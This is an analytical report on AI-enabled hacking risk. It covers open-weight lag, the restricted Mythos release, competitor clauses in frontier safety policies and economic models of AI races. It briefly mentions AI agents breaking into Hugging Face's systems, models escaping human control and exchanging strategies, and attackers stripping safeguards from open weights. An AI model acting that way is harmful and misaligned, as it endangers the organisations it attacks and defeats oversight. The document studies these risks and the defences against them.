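It is also unclear whether the lag is shrinking. AISI's newer figure for hacking is clearly shorter than the 6 to 10 months it had measured for open-weight models released between January and September 2025. But Epoch AI's average lag for overall ability rose slightly, from about three months in October 2025 to four in May 2026.

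Suppose that 10 people a month try to misuse a new model and its safeguards stop eight of them. Without safeguards, 240 attempts would get help over two years. If a comparable unguarded model appears after six months and everyone who is refused then switches to it, the safeguards keep 48 of those attempts from getting help, or 20%. With a lag of four months the figure is 32 (13%), and with eight months it is 64 (27%). If a quarter of the refused attackers never switch, because they don't know about the other model or can't run it, the six-month figure rises by 36 to 84, or 35%.

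One developer's safeguards can keep an ability from attackers for less time than the measured lag between private and open-weight models. The lag starts when the best private model comes out, so a developer that reaches the same ability two months later has only four months left of a six-month lag. A private rival with poor safeguards can also give attackers that ability before any open-weight model does. Attackers who need only the abilities of last year's models can already get them elsewhere.

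A careful developer may even shorten the time before a less guarded alternative appears by selling access to its own model. Axios' *China's new open-source model accelerates AI hacking threat* (2026) reports that researchers at the security company Graphistry suggested Z.ai had trained GLM-5.2 on the outputs of GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8 without permission. Z.ai did not respond to Axios' request for comment. If the researchers are right, the American companies' products helped create the less guarded alternative.

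### Safeguards for models that anyone can download

A developer that releases a model's weights may give attackers an alternative when other companies' safeguards block them. Anyone who has the weights can remove the model's trained safeguards, so the risk depends on what the model could do for a determined attacker, regardless of how well it refuses harmful requests at release.

OpenAI tried to estimate this before it released gpt-oss, a pair of open-weight models, in August 2025. For *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs*, Wallace, Watkins and colleagues (2025) made versions of the models that were as capable as possible in biology and hacking, to see what a skilled and well-funded attacker might achieve. They compared them with other companies' open-weight models, including those from DeepSeek, Moonshot AI and Alibaba, and with OpenAI's private model o3.

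Even the enhanced versions did worse than o3, which OpenAI had judged to be below its "High" danger level in both fields. In biology, gpt-oss added at most slightly to what rival open-weight models already offered. These results contributed to OpenAI's decision to release the models. Epoch AI's general index is consistent with this comparison, although it doesn't measure dangerous skills separately. It gives the larger gpt-oss model 141, against 142 for a DeepSeek model released in May 2025 and 146 for an Alibaba model released that July.

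Compared with rivals' models, gpt-oss seems to add little risk, because an attacker who could not download it would have downloaded something about as good. If DeepSeek and Alibaba had kept their weights private, gpt-oss would have added much more risk. The comparison with o3 is more robust because it depends only on whether OpenAI judged o3 correctly, not on what other companies release.

Developers can also keep dangerous knowledge out of a model from the start. In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) removed text related to biological threats from the training data and trained several models from scratch on the rest. The models had 6.9 billion parameters, which is small by current standards. They knew much less about the filtered topics than models trained on unfiltered data, and did as well on unrelated ones.

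The researchers then tried to restore the missing knowledge by training the filtered models on the relevant text. The models withstood up to 10,000 steps of this training, over ten times as many as models protected by earlier methods. Filtering is much closer to a lasting safeguard than training a model to refuse. But it leaves a large gap, because the models could still use dangerous information supplied with the question, for instance through a search tool.

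Filtering is also easier in some fields than in others. A model can be a useful assistant without detailed knowledge of dangerous pathogens. Hacking knowledge is harder to filter out, because finding flaws in programs uses the same skills as writing and repairing programs. Filtering by one developer also doesn't affect the open-weight models that others have already released. It would extend the period of protection most if the developers of the strongest open-weight models adopted it, because their models are the ones that end that period.

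### The restricted release of Mythos

Anthropic tried to use the lag in 2026. On 7 April it gave a group of technology and security companies early access to Claude Mythos Preview, its most capable model at the time, and withheld it from the public. Nolan (2026) reported in Fortune that the company feared the model would make large AI-driven cyberattacks more likely. Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* describes the aim as giving a head start to defenders of the software that billions of people depend on. The launch partners included Apple, Google, Microsoft, JPMorganChase and the Linux Foundation, which supports the free operating system that runs much of the internet.

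Independent tests support the view that Mythos Preview was unusually good at hacking. Epoch AI combined about fifteen tests of hacking skill and called the model a major advance in exploit development (turning a software flaw into a working attack). It was also the first model to complete AISI's simulation of a 32-step attack on a company network, which would take a human expert about 20 hours.

OpenAI released GPT-5.5 on 23 April, 16 days after Anthropic's announcement, and it nearly matched Mythos Preview. Axios' *OpenAI isn't far behind Mythos' hacking powers* (2026) reports that GPT-5.5 completed the 32-step attack in two of ten attempts, against three of ten for Mythos Preview. On AISI's expert-level tasks, GPT-5.5 scored slightly higher, at 71.4% against 68.6%, according to Digital Watch's *GPT-5.5 ranks among strongest models in UK cyber evaluation*. In May AISI tested a newer version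 of Mythos Preview, which completed the attack in six of ten attempts, while GPT-5.5 completed it in three. Ten attempts are too few to rank the models confidently, but their capabilities were clearly similar.

This weakened Anthropic's restriction without making it useless. GPT-5.5 was available to paying customers, so an attacker no longer needed Mythos Preview. But OpenAI kept the weights private, so its safeguards still applied. While these were the only two models of their class, the protection was only as good as the weaker of the two companies' safeguards.

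Open-weight models took longer. When Z.ai released GLM-5.2 in June, *Open-Weight Model Advances Make the Mythos Debate Moot* (Uren, 2026) argued that freely available models had caught up and that governments could no longer keep such abilities out of the wrong hands. Two security companies had found GLM-5.2 level with leading American models at investigating attacks and finding software flaws. But CAISI and AISI both placed its hacking ability nearer to that of Claude Opus 4.6, from February. In AISI's 32-step attack, it kept pace with Opus 4.6 for about eleven steps and then stalled. Uren's argument was right about many ordinary uses but premature about the long attacks that had set Mythos Preview apart.

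The next candidates were still behind. Moonshot AI announced Kimi K3 in July. *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026), a joint test by the two government institutes, placed it significantly below the latest private models. Z.ai announced GLM-5.3 in August. According to Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026), Z.ai considered the model so good at exploiting security flaws that it held back the weights for two weeks of testing and safety work. *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains* reports that Z.ai then released the weights under a permissive licence.

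GLM-5.3 matched the best private models of six to seven months earlier, by Epoch AI's measure. Counting back from August gives January or February 2026, before Mythos Preview. If the same lag applied to Mythos Preview, an open-weight equivalent would arrive in October or November. It could arrive later, because Mythos Preview was a sudden jump, and AISI warns that its lag measurements don't predict whether open-weight models will repeat such jumps.

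So the restriction gave defenders sole use of this class of model for 16 days, and perhaps half a year or more before anyone could download an equivalent. Anthropic did not control the 16 days, which depended on OpenAI's release schedule, and the longer period depended on both companies keeping their weights private.

### What can defenders do in the meantime?

The lag is worth more if defenders use it. Suppose they get a new model as soon as it exists and need nine months to find and repair the flaws it can exploit. If attackers get an equivalent model at the same time, the flaws remain exposed for nine months. A lag of four months reduces that to five. Each extra month of lag removes another month of exposure, but a lag longer than nine months adds no further benefit for those flaws.

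Software companies fixed many flaws in 2026. Anthropic first gave Claude Mythos Preview to nearly 50 partners, then invited about 150 more organisations in June, according to Engadget's *Anthropic expands its Claude Mythos preview to more partners*. Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026) noted a spike in publicly reported software flaws after Mythos appeared, and took it as a sign that AI was finding them at scale. Martin (2026), in *UK faces 'unprecedented rise' in cyberattacks in coming months, warns cyber chief*, reports that by November major companies were fixing hundreds of flaws in a single update, and the Linux kernel project had fixed more than a thousand in a month. These fixes can't all be credited to Mythos Preview, because people looking for flaws could also use GPT-5.5 and other models.

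A security fix protects a computer only after the owner installs it, and publishing the fix can show attackers where the flaw was. In October Epoch AI reported that GLM-5.3 had turned published Firefox security fixes into working attacks before users received the update. It did this for six releases, for about $1,000 each. Defenders who use the months of protection to find flaws may therefore lose much of the benefit if they are slow to distribute the fixes.

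Open-weight models help defenders too. The AI company Hugging Face used GLM-5.2 to protect itself when OpenAI's AI agents broke into its systems in July 2026, as The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t* reports. Hugging Face's chief executive, Clem Delangue, argues that a system that stops one attack can then stop millions more. Papadatos, a critic quoted in the same article, considers this overstated because a criminal group can change its tactics in a week and a hospital cannot. Delangue's argument fits companies with strong technical teams, but most of the organisations that criminals attack are more like Papadatos's hospital. A few months' delay helps them more than a free model they have no staff to run.

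Organisations can also prepare without any advanced model. After two AI models solved AISI's hardest simulation, the UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) advised companies in December 2026 to connect fewer systems to the internet and install security fixes within hours, according to KBY Technologies' *NCSC AI Cyber Step Change* (2026). If open-weight models stay six to seven months behind in hacking ability, one could solve the same simulation by about the middle of 2027.

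### What attackers used in 2026

For most of the year, defenders seemed to be ahead. In September, *AI is set to help cyber attackers much more than defenders* (Martin, 2026) reported that software makers had been issuing fixes at record rates since June, but that attacks had not risen comparably. In November, the NCSC announced that it had seen "a marked rise" in AI-assisted attacks since September. *UK cyber agency seeing ‘marked rise’ in AI-driven attacks* (Martin, 2026) describes how attackers were using software designed for authorised security testing, in which AI agents search a target for weaknesses and exploit them. The agency attributed the lower cost of these attacks largely to the wide availability of this software, combined with "cheap, capable open models or illegal API resellers", which sell access to models without permission.

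One would expect this if attackers choose whichever model is cheap and will carry out their requests. The NCSC had earlier forecast that most criminal groups would adapt commercial and open-source models instead of building their own. But the agency did not report how many of the attackers had first tried a well-guarded model and been refused. Some may have started with an open-weight model because it was cheap, in which case a private developer's safeguards made no difference to them.

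The rise is also only weak evidence that restricting Mythos Preview failed. The attackers exploited known weaknesses with tools that the NCSC considered no more capable than those a typical attacker could already obtain. AI made the attackers faster and more thorough. Models much less capable than Mythos Preview were enough for this, so the necessary abilities were already available to attackers before Anthropic restricted anything. The restriction may still have delayed attacks that do require a model as capable as Mythos Preview.

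Resold access is a separate problem from substitution. If a reseller offers a private model, the model's developer can still look for suspicious accounts and close them. That lowers the risk from its own model, but it lowers total risk only to the extent that the reseller's customers don't switch to an open-weight model. At the prices AISI found, many of them probably would. The NCSC judged that ordinary good security practice could have prevented nearly all the attacks it had seen, and that remedy doesn't depend on which model attackers choose.

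## Should a developer relax its safeguards when a rival's are weaker?

If attackers can get the help they want from a rival's model, a developer may wonder whether its own stricter safeguards are worthwhile. Several companies have answered this in advance in their frontier safety policies, which set out the dangerous capabilities they test for and the safeguards those capabilities require. A competitor clause in such a policy makes the safeguards depend on what rival developers do. In October 2025, Williams and colleagues counted thirteen organisations with a policy. At least six of them (Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and Amazon) measured their own models' risk against competitors' models, explicitly or implicitly.

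Relaxing safeguards to match the weakest rival's adds nothing to total risk if attackers always find the weakest safeguards, but it adds risk if each developer's hazards are independent. The argument for competitor clauses depends on something close to the first case, and most of the objections concern harms that don't fit it.

### From an emergency exit to a broader one

Anthropic published the first frontier safety policy, its Responsible Scaling Policy (RSP), in September 2023. The company promised not to train or deploy models capable of catastrophic harm unless its safeguards kept the risk acceptable. It could loosen these restrictions only in an "extreme emergency", for example if a malicious developer was advancing so recklessly that a global catastrophe was imminent and AI could help prevent it. Even then, it would act only in consultation with government authorities.

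In October 2024 Anthropic widened this exception in a footnote. It had applied only when a catastrophe was imminent, but now it also applied if another developer had passed, or was about to pass, one of Anthropic's danger thresholds without equivalent safeguards and so posed a serious risk to the world. Anthropic might then lower its own safeguards, because it would add little to the risk. If it did, it promised to acknowledge the overall risk from AI, including its own systems, and to press the US government to regulate. Without the exception, if Anthropic could not protect a dangerous model even with stopgap measures, the policy required it to withdraw the model or delete its weights, and to pause the training of equally capable models.

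In April 2025, OpenAI added a clause to its framework that lets it relax its safeguards if another frontier developer releases a high-risk system without comparable ones. Its first framework, from 2023, had no such clause. OpenAI must first rigorously confirm the release and judge that relaxing its safeguards would not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm. It must also announce the change, keep its safeguards more protective than the other developer's, and share information to support that claim. Fortune (2025) reported that critics of the new framework attacked the clause, among other points.

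Google DeepMind moved partly in the other direction. In February 2025 it wrote that its adoption of its own protocols might depend on whether others adopted similar ones. It deleted that sentence in September 2025, but kept the view that some measures lose much of their social value unless the whole industry applies them. It also reserved the right to protect a model's weights less strictly if less secure, publicly available models could do nearly everything the model could. This is one of the easier comparisons to defend, since a thief would gain little from stealing the weights.

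Meta, Microsoft and Amazon made comparison with rivals' models part of how they assess danger. Under Meta's 2025 framework, for instance, a model reaches the critical level only if a catastrophic attack could not happen without it. A company with such a rule may never have to lower a safeguard, because once a rival releases a similar model, the company's own model no longer counts as dangerous enough to need one.

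### Anthropic's version 3

Anthropic replaced its policy on 24 February 2026 and no longer promises to keep the absolute risk from its own models acceptable whatever its rivals do. As of 2 December, the latest version it listed was *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), in force since 8 July. Anthropic explains the change as a collective action problem, in which no company can achieve alone what all of them could together. It argues that if one developer paused to improve its safeguards while others carried on, "the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace", and the careful developer would lose its ability to do safety research.

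Anthropic (2026) also described practical problems with the old policy when it announced the change. Danger thresholds had proved ambiguous. Its models passed most of the quick tests of biological knowledge, so it could no longer argue strongly that the risk was low. But passing those tests didn't establish that the risk was high, and laboratory trials took so long that more powerful models were available before the trials finished. Governments had acted slowly, and some later safeguards looked impossible for one company to implement alone. The research institute RAND, for example, had described its highest security level for model weights as "currently not possible" and likely to require help from national security agencies.

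Anthropic therefore separated what it plans to do alone from what it recommends for the whole industry. The two differ greatly for the most dangerous capabilities. If a model could replace the scarce experts needed to develop new biological weapons, the company plans to extend its existing protections to more kinds of use and advise policymakers on detecting such threats. For the industry, it recommends that developers make a strong argument that the model would not make attackers significantly more likely to cause a catastrophe, even if they stole its weights. Making that argument would probably require security that can resist government hackers.

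Appendix A of the policy connects the two by listing three situations in which Anthropic promises to do more.

| Scenario | When it applies | What Anthropic promises |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic in the lead | It has or will soon have a "highly capable" model, and clear evidence shows that no competitor will soon have one | To delay development and deployment as needed until it can argue strongly that it has contained catastrophic risk, or until it no longer has a significant lead |
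| Competitors have strong safety measures | Strong evidence shows that every competitor with such a model, or close to one, can make that argument | To match or exceed those competitors' overall risk reduction, with delays if needed |
| General upleveling | Strong evidence shows that a competitor has a significantly better safeguard, which Anthropic could copy at similar or lower cost | To make a significant effort to match it, but not necessarily to delay |

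A model counts as "highly capable" only if it can replace all of Anthropic's research scientists and engineers at a competitive cost, or if AI is speeding up its own development enough to double the pace of progress. Below that level, only the promise to copy better safeguards applies, and that promise doesn't require any delay.

Anthropic's promises to delay also don't cover every case involving highly capable models. Suppose Anthropic and two rivals all have such models, and one of the rivals is careless. Neither promise applies, because Anthropic has no clear lead and not every competitor has strong safety measures. Yet a company in this position would feel great pressure to cut corners. Anthropic's own plans would still hold, and it writes that it would "strongly consider" pausing in cases the appendix doesn't cover.

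Williams and Freund point out in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* that Anthropic has reversed its default. Under the old policy, it started from strong future safeguards and could weaken them if competitors did not adopt similar ones. Now it starts from weaker safeguards and strengthens them if competitors strengthen theirs or if it has a clear lead. The change matters most when nobody knows much about the rivals, because uncertainty used to be a reason to keep the stronger safeguards. Anthropic now promises to do more only if there is clear or strong evidence, so uncertainty leaves the weaker safeguards in place.

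Anthropic added checks. It now publishes a Risk Report every three to six months on the dangers of its models and its reasons for going ahead with them. If it considers the industry-wide risk high but proceeds partly because rivals pose the same risk, it must explain the comparison and describe what it has done to encourage regulation. If the comparison is a major factor in the decision, its board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, an outside body that oversees the company's mission, must both approve the report.

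### Why let a rival's behaviour count?

The basic argument for relaxing a safeguard is that the people working on it might prevent more harm by working on something else. For example, a company might employ fifty engineers to keep attackers from using its model for a task that a free model does equally well. Williams and colleagues, who criticise competitor clauses, find this reasoning intuitively plausible. A company may also fear falling behind rivals that spend less on safeguards, although none of the policies that Williams and colleagues reviewed gave this as an explicit reason.

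Holden Karnofsky, who works at Anthropic and led the development of version 3, goes further and argues that the old policy was making the company's decisions worse. The next thresholds seemed to require protection against state-backed attackers, and he saw no plausible way to achieve that in time without pausing, potentially for years, or doing something almost as drastic. Declaring that a model had crossed a threshold could therefore have been extremely damaging to Anthropic. He does not think the company made unreasonable decisions, but he felt pressure to conclude that its models had not crossed the thresholds.

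Karnofsky also doubts that a company could alert the world by pausing alone. A developer may lose the ability to show its model is safe long before it can convince anyone else that the model is dangerous. Anthropic adopted stricter protections against biological weapons in May 2025 because it could no longer make a good case that the risk was low. Nine months later, after a well-resourced trial, it still had no compelling evidence that the risk was high. Karnofsky expects that a company pausing in those conditions would look alarmist, and that some rivals would treat the pause as an opportunity.

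He also argues that people work hardest towards goals that are ambitious but achievable. Anthropic's promise to make its models hard to misuse for biological weapons was such a goal, he says, and it led researchers to prioritise better classifiers and many departments to cooperate. The more distant requirements produced no such urgency because they seemed too far out of reach. Version 3 therefore includes a public roadmap of non-binding goals.

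There is a little evidence about how well this works. Anthropic set itself the goal of finding ways around its own biological and chemical weapons classifiers at least as well as all the outside participants in its bounty programme combined. Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* records that it met the goal on 6 October 2026, almost three months early. But the company judged its own success and had been moderately confident from the start that it would reach the goal. One case can't show whether a public goal motivates people as much as the threat of a pause.

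Karnofsky makes a good case against promising the impossible, but it is a weaker case for relaxing a safeguard that already works. Williams and Freund note that version 3 left Anthropic's existing protections in place and weakened only its commitments about future ones.

### Three judgements that can go wrong

Before relaxing a safeguard, a company must establish that a rival's model has crossed a danger threshold, that the rival's safeguards are weaker, and that relaxing its own would not meaningfully raise total risk. Williams and colleagues argue that all three are hard to judge, and that companies don't explain in their policies how they would judge them.

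Developers struggle to judge how dangerous even their own models are. When Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 with stricter protections in May 2025, it had not determined whether the model had crossed the threshold that required them. To assess a rival's model, it might have to rely on published results, which may be incomplete, use different tests or exaggerate what the model can do. Companies occasionally test one another's models, which helps. A company that overestimates how dangerous a rival's model is may relax its own safeguards even though nothing equally dangerous is available elsewhere.

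Safeguards can be even harder to compare from outside. Companies keep some of them secret for security or commercial reasons, and outside testers may not notice precautions that the developer took before release. Two companies can also reach the same level of protection by different methods. Williams and colleagues add that companies seem to lack rigorous ways of measuring how well their own safeguards work. A company that underestimates a rival's protection may end up with the weakest safeguards of any developer while believing that it has only lowered them to the rival's level.

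A company has to decide how large an increase in total risk would be meaningful, and work out how far it can weaken each safeguard without exceeding that. For misuse, the limit depends partly on whether attackers know about the rival's model and can easily switch to it, which GovAI doubts.

A company that gets each of these three judgements right nine times out of ten will get all three right only 73% of the time if its errors are independent. They are unlikely to be independent, because a company that would save money by relaxing its safeguards has a reason to err in the same direction each time.

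### Harms that add up

Even a perfectly informed company can raise total risk by relaxing its safeguards to match a careless rival's, because many harms don't depend on the weakest safeguard. Some grow with the number of people who use a flawed model. Suppose two chatbots have 100 million users each. Each year, through bad medical advice or by worsening a mental illness, one seriously harms ten users per million and the other harms two per million. Together they harm 1,200 people a year. If the safer company relaxes its safeguards to its rival's level, the total rises to 2,000.

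Williams and colleagues think the argument for relaxing safeguards is even weaker for what they call autonomy risks, such as a model escaping human control. If one careless model has a 1% chance of causing such an event, a second could roughly double the total risk, to 1.99% if the two risks are independent. A careful developer whose own model carries a 0.1% risk would therefore raise the total from about 1.1% to 1.99% by relaxing its safeguards to the rival's level. The outcome could be worse if several models escaped, since they might exchange code and strategies or reinforce one another's harmful behaviour.

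A competitor clause is therefore easiest to defend when the risk is misuse by attackers who can freely choose among equally capable models. OpenAI's clause at least applies separately to each area of capability, so a rival's weak protection against hacking would not by itself justify relaxing safeguards in biology. Anthropic's October 2024 clause had no such limit. Any of the company's thresholds could trigger it, including the one for AI systems that automate AI research, where loss of control is a central worry.

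Other industries also measure new risks against existing ones, but usually not against the worst competitor. European transport regulators apply the principle that a new system must be no more dangerous than the state of the art. Williams and colleagues find it hard to imagine an airline persuading a regulator that it may weaken its precautions because a competitor has killed more passengers. They note that biologists sometimes do reason this way, treating work with a virus as less risky if many laboratories already hold it, but those biologists work under strict regulation.

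A court might not accept the reasoning either. Williams and colleagues give the example of a man who worked at five asbestos mines, any two of which would have exposed him to enough asbestos to cause his cancer. Each mine's owner could truthfully argue that he would have become ill anyway. Some courts would still hold every owner liable, because otherwise nobody would be responsible. A developer that recognised a danger and then weakened its protection could be in a particularly poor position, since it could hardly argue that the harm was unforeseeable.

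### How small adjustments accumulate

Suppose total risk is 10%, and a company relaxes a safeguard because doing so would raise the risk by only a twentieth, to 10.5%. Other companies then make the same decision, each raising the current risk by a twentieth. After ten such changes, total risk is 10% × 1.05¹⁰, or 16.3%, which is 63% higher than at the start. Each company could still call its own contribution small, because no single change added as much as one percentage point.

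Williams and colleagues compare this to the frog that fails to notice the water slowly heating. They also describe a faster version, in which one company abandons a safeguard and several others follow at once to stay competitive. When many companies have competitor clauses, the least responsible company can in effect set the standard for the rest.

A fixed baseline would prevent this gradual increase in risk. If no company could let total risk rise above 10.5%, the first adjustment would reach the limit and the other nine would be forbidden. But nobody can measure total risk that precisely, and no company is accountable for the adjustments that others have already made. A regulator or another body that tracked the total could at least notice the trend.

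OpenAI's promise to stay more protective than the rival is a partial remedy. Two companies that both make this promise can't push each other into weaker safeguards, because neither may go below the other. But the promise still allows safeguards to weaken a lot. If four developers each stop 90% of harmful requests and a fifth stops only 40%, the four could all drop to 41% without breaking it. If a newcomer later stops only 20%, they could relax again.

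Disclosure is the other common reply. A company that must announce a relaxation gives outsiders a chance to challenge its reasoning, and may decide against relaxing to avoid embarrassment. Karnofsky is sceptical that this works as a deterrent. He feared that if Anthropic had used its old exit in the political climate of early 2026, nobody would have been alarmed, and other developers would have learned that they could drop inconvenient commitments with few consequences. If he is right, disclosure does little to deter a company, though it may still leave a useful record for regulators.

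### The objections to version 3

Critics of version 3 object most strongly to the loss of the pause commitment. Many people had understood the old policy as a binding promise, and some say that Anthropic employees had described it to them that way. The critics argue that a commitment is worth little if a company can rewrite it when it becomes hard to keep. Karnofsky accepts significant responsibility for the change and agrees that Anthropic had given people the impression that the policy was binding. He replies that the policy always allowed for revision and that changing it took about a year of effort. That effort shows that the company did not make the change casually, but the people who had relied on the promise still had no say in the company's decision.

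Williams and Freund were also negative at first. They thought that dropping the commitment made Anthropic more likely to deploy models with unacceptable risks, because admitting the danger in a Risk Report and defending the decision to go ahead would attract less attention than breaking a promise. They also feared that other companies would weaken their policies without adopting the new reports. On reflection they became more positive, because they had never thought Anthropic was likely to pause and they preferred an honest statement of its limits to a promise it would not keep.

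They still think Anthropic could have promised more without waiting for rivals. It could have guaranteed a minimum number of staff for its safety goals, or required the board's approval before releasing any model above a certain capability level. Neither would have been a great burden. They also argue that if the underlying problem is collective action, Anthropic should, by its own logic, campaign harder for regulation.

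### Has anyone used a competitor clause?

No developer appears to have announced that it relaxed a safeguard under a competitor clause. Anthropic rewrote its policy instead of invoking its clause. In the July 2026 version, it still says the situation it fears, in which a careful developer pauses while others move forward without strong safeguards, "has not yet arisen".

However, rivals' behaviour can influence a company's decision even if the company doesn't formally use a clause. OpenAI's comparison of gpt-oss with rivals' open-weight models contributed to its decision to release the weights, but OpenAI did not need its clause because it had also judged the models to be below its own "High" danger level. If a company builds the comparison into its definition of danger, as Meta did, outsiders might never learn that a rival's release changed the outcome.

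Anthropic has also shown that it will sometimes delay a model without having committed to do so. In April 2026 it clarified that it could still pause whenever it thought appropriate. On 30 November it delayed its latest frontier model by six weeks to develop better protections against unauthorised hacking (Johnson, 2026, *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security*). Amodei added that he could extend the delay if the company was not satisfied with its progress by January. He still considers stopping AI development infeasible and undesirable, but he now argues that developers need to slow down enough to keep it safe. The critics' fear that Anthropic would never hold back a model without a binding promise therefore looks too strong. But six weeks is short compared with the years of delay that Karnofsky thought the old policy might have required, and it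 is weak evidence of what the company would do if waiting threatened its place at the frontier.

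## If one developer slows down, what do its rivals do?

When Anthropic gave up its promise to pause alone, it relied on a prediction that its rivals would carry on and the least careful of them would set the pace. Rivals might instead speed up to seize the lead, or slow down too because the race had become less intense. Economists and philosophers have built models of when each response is likely, and events in the second half of 2026 offer a first chance to compare those models with what companies did.

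### A race in which safety costs speed

*Racing to the Precipice* (Stuart Armstrong, Nick Bostrom and Carl Shulman, 2016) presents an early model of an AI race. Several teams compete to build the first powerful AI system, which determines the outcome for everyone. Luck determines each team's capability, and each team chooses a safety level between 0 and 1. Safety slows a team down, so the team with the highest capability minus safety wins. The winner's safety level is the probability that its system causes no disaster.

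Suppose teams' capabilities fall at random between 0 and 1, and each team considers a rival's victory as bad as a disaster. If no team knows anyone's capability, even its own, each of n teams chooses a safety level of 1/n in equilibrium. Two teams each choose 0.5, which leaves a 50% risk of disaster, while five teams each choose 0.2, which raises the risk to 80%. A team benefits from its own precautions only if it wins, and it is less likely to win when it has more competitors.

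The more teams know about capabilities, the more dangerous the race becomes. If all capabilities are public, the team in second place knows that it will lose unless it takes risks, so it drops its safety level to zero. The leader then can't choose a safety level higher than its lead without losing, so a lead of 0.3 limits it to a safety level of 0.3. The average lead is a third with two teams, which gives a risk of 67%, and a sixth with five teams, which gives a risk of 83%.

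| Range of capability | What teams know | Risk with two teams | Risk with five teams |
|---|---|---:|---:|
| 0 to 1 | Nothing | 50% | 80% |
| 0 to 1 | Everyone's capability | 67% | 83% |
| 0 to 4 | Nothing | 0% | 20% |
| 0 to 4 | Everyone's capability | 23% | 45% |

The lower half of the table shows why Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman worried most about races in which taking risks matters more than skill. When capabilities vary widely, the best team is often so far ahead that it can be careful without losing the race.

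We can also use this model to see what happens if the leading team commits to full safety, whatever the others do. In the version with public capabilities between 0 and 1, this commitment lowers the risk from 67% to 33% when there are two teams. The second team no longer has to abandon all its precautions to win, because it only has to stay ahead of a very cautious competitor. With three teams, the risk stays at 75% because the other two still race each other.

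### What a developer gains by going faster

Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman count only the winner's risk, but *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (Gan, 2026) also includes the danger that the other developers add along the way. It models three identical developers during a takeoff period, which begins when AI can automate machine-learning engineering and ends when AI surpasses human scientists in every field. Each developer chooses what share of its computing power to use for making its models more capable. It always devotes 5% to safety research and uses the rest to serve customers.

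A catastrophe caused by any of the three developers destroys the value of all three. Safety knowledge builds up month by month, so a slower developer knows more about safety when it reaches each level of capability. But it also spends longer running systems that are already dangerous. In Gan's main calculations, the effect of the added knowledge is larger, so going more slowly reduces risk.

The developers also compete for a commercial prize worth half of the industry's eventual value. Arriving early improves a developer's chances of winning it, but a developer that is a year ahead of two rivals that are level with each other wins 55% of the time.

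Gan measures danger as a hazard, the monthly rate at which a catastrophe occurs if none has happened yet. Hazards add up over time, so 1% a month for a year gives a cumulative hazard of 0.12, or about an 11% chance of catastrophe. If every developer slowed its research enough to arrive one month later, the industry's cumulative hazard would fall by an amount V, which Gan calls the value of a month. If only one of N developers did this, the hazard would fall by V/N, because the others would be as dangerous as before.

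The developer pays for this delay in two ways. It receives its eventual value a month later, which costs it r, the monthly discount rate. It is also less likely to win the prize. That costs it κ(N − 1)π/N, where κ measures how much a month's head start improves the odds and π is the prize's share of the industry's value. The developer accepts the delay only if the benefit is at least as large as the cost:

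V/N ≥ r + κ(N − 1)π/N

Multiplying both sides by N gives the hurdle that the value of a month has to clear:

V ≥ Nr + κ(N − 1)π

Gan uses N = 3, r = 0.25%, κ = 0.075 and π = 0.5. The first term is then 0.75% and the second is 7.5%, so a racing developer accepts another month of delay only if it would be worth about 8.3% a month. Under a common rule that slows all three developers equally, the hurdle is r, or 0.25%, because one of them will win the prize in any case and each month of delay reduces the danger from all of them.

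Another month of delay becomes less valuable as development slows, so each developer slows down until the value of another month falls to the minimum it requires to delay further. As a result, developers end up moving at very different speeds.

| Situation | Computing power spent on capability research | Takeoff period | Risk of catastrophe |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Three developers race | 50% | 18 months | 75% |
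| Common rule, with at most 12 months' delay | 7.7% | 30 months | 47% |
| Three developers, but speed doesn't affect who wins the prize | 0.33% | 55 months | 12% |
| Common rule, with no limit on the delay | 0.06% | 69 months | 6% |

Developers spend as much as 50% of their computing power on capability research only because they both want the prize and know that a developer acting alone gives up a whole month to remove only a third of the danger. The prize alone would lead to a slower race. If each developer still competed for it but counted the full hazard from its own research, instead of a third, the risk would fall from 75% to 33%.

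### How far do rivals follow?

Gan then has one of the three developers adopt the pace of the unlimited common rule while the other two remain free to choose their own. The restrained developer cuts capability research from 50% of its computing power to 0.06%, which practically takes it out of the race. Its rivals also cut their share, but only to 35%. Total risk falls from 75% to 57%, and this 18-point drop is 27% of the reduction that the common rule would achieve.

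About three-quarters of this reduction comes from the restrained developer's own systems, and the rest comes from its influence on rivals. When all three developers race, their cumulative hazard is 1.386, with each contributing 0.462. Restraint lowers the one developer's contribution to about 0.020. If its rivals did not change their pace, the total would be 0.944, a risk of 61%. The rivals' response lowers the risk further, to 57%.

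The rivals' slowdown is even smaller when measured in time. Computing power doubles every six months in this model, so a developer that uses a smaller share of it for research soon makes up much of the difference. Cutting that share from 50% to 35% delays the rivals by only about two months, from 18 months to 20.

Milder restraint achieves a similar fraction of what a common rule at the same pace would.

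| Research share of the restrained developer | Rivals' research share | Risk if one developer slows | Risk if all three slow | Fraction of the common rule's gain |
|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| 0.06% | 35% | 57% | 6% | 27% |
| 5% | 44% | 65% | 40% | 28% |
| 10% | 46% | 68% | 52% | 30% |

The rivals slow down because they have more to lose from a catastrophe. With one competitor almost out of the contest, each rival's chance of winning the prize rises from a third to nearly a half. But speed also becomes more valuable, because a head start changes the odds more in a close contest between two developers than in one among three.

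Which effect is stronger depends on the size of the prize. If one of N equal developers slows down slightly, its rivals also slow down if the prize is worth more than N(N − 2) times the value that each developer keeps whether it wins or not, and speed up if it is worth less. With three developers, the threshold is 3 times that value, which is the ratio Gan uses, so the rivals would not react to a very small slowdown. With five developers, it is 15 times. A small slowdown is therefore more likely to make rivals speed up when there are many developers than when there are few.

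The threshold changes if the restrained developer practically drops out. With three developers, the same formula implies that the other two then speed up only if the prize is worth less than the value each of them keeps anyway.

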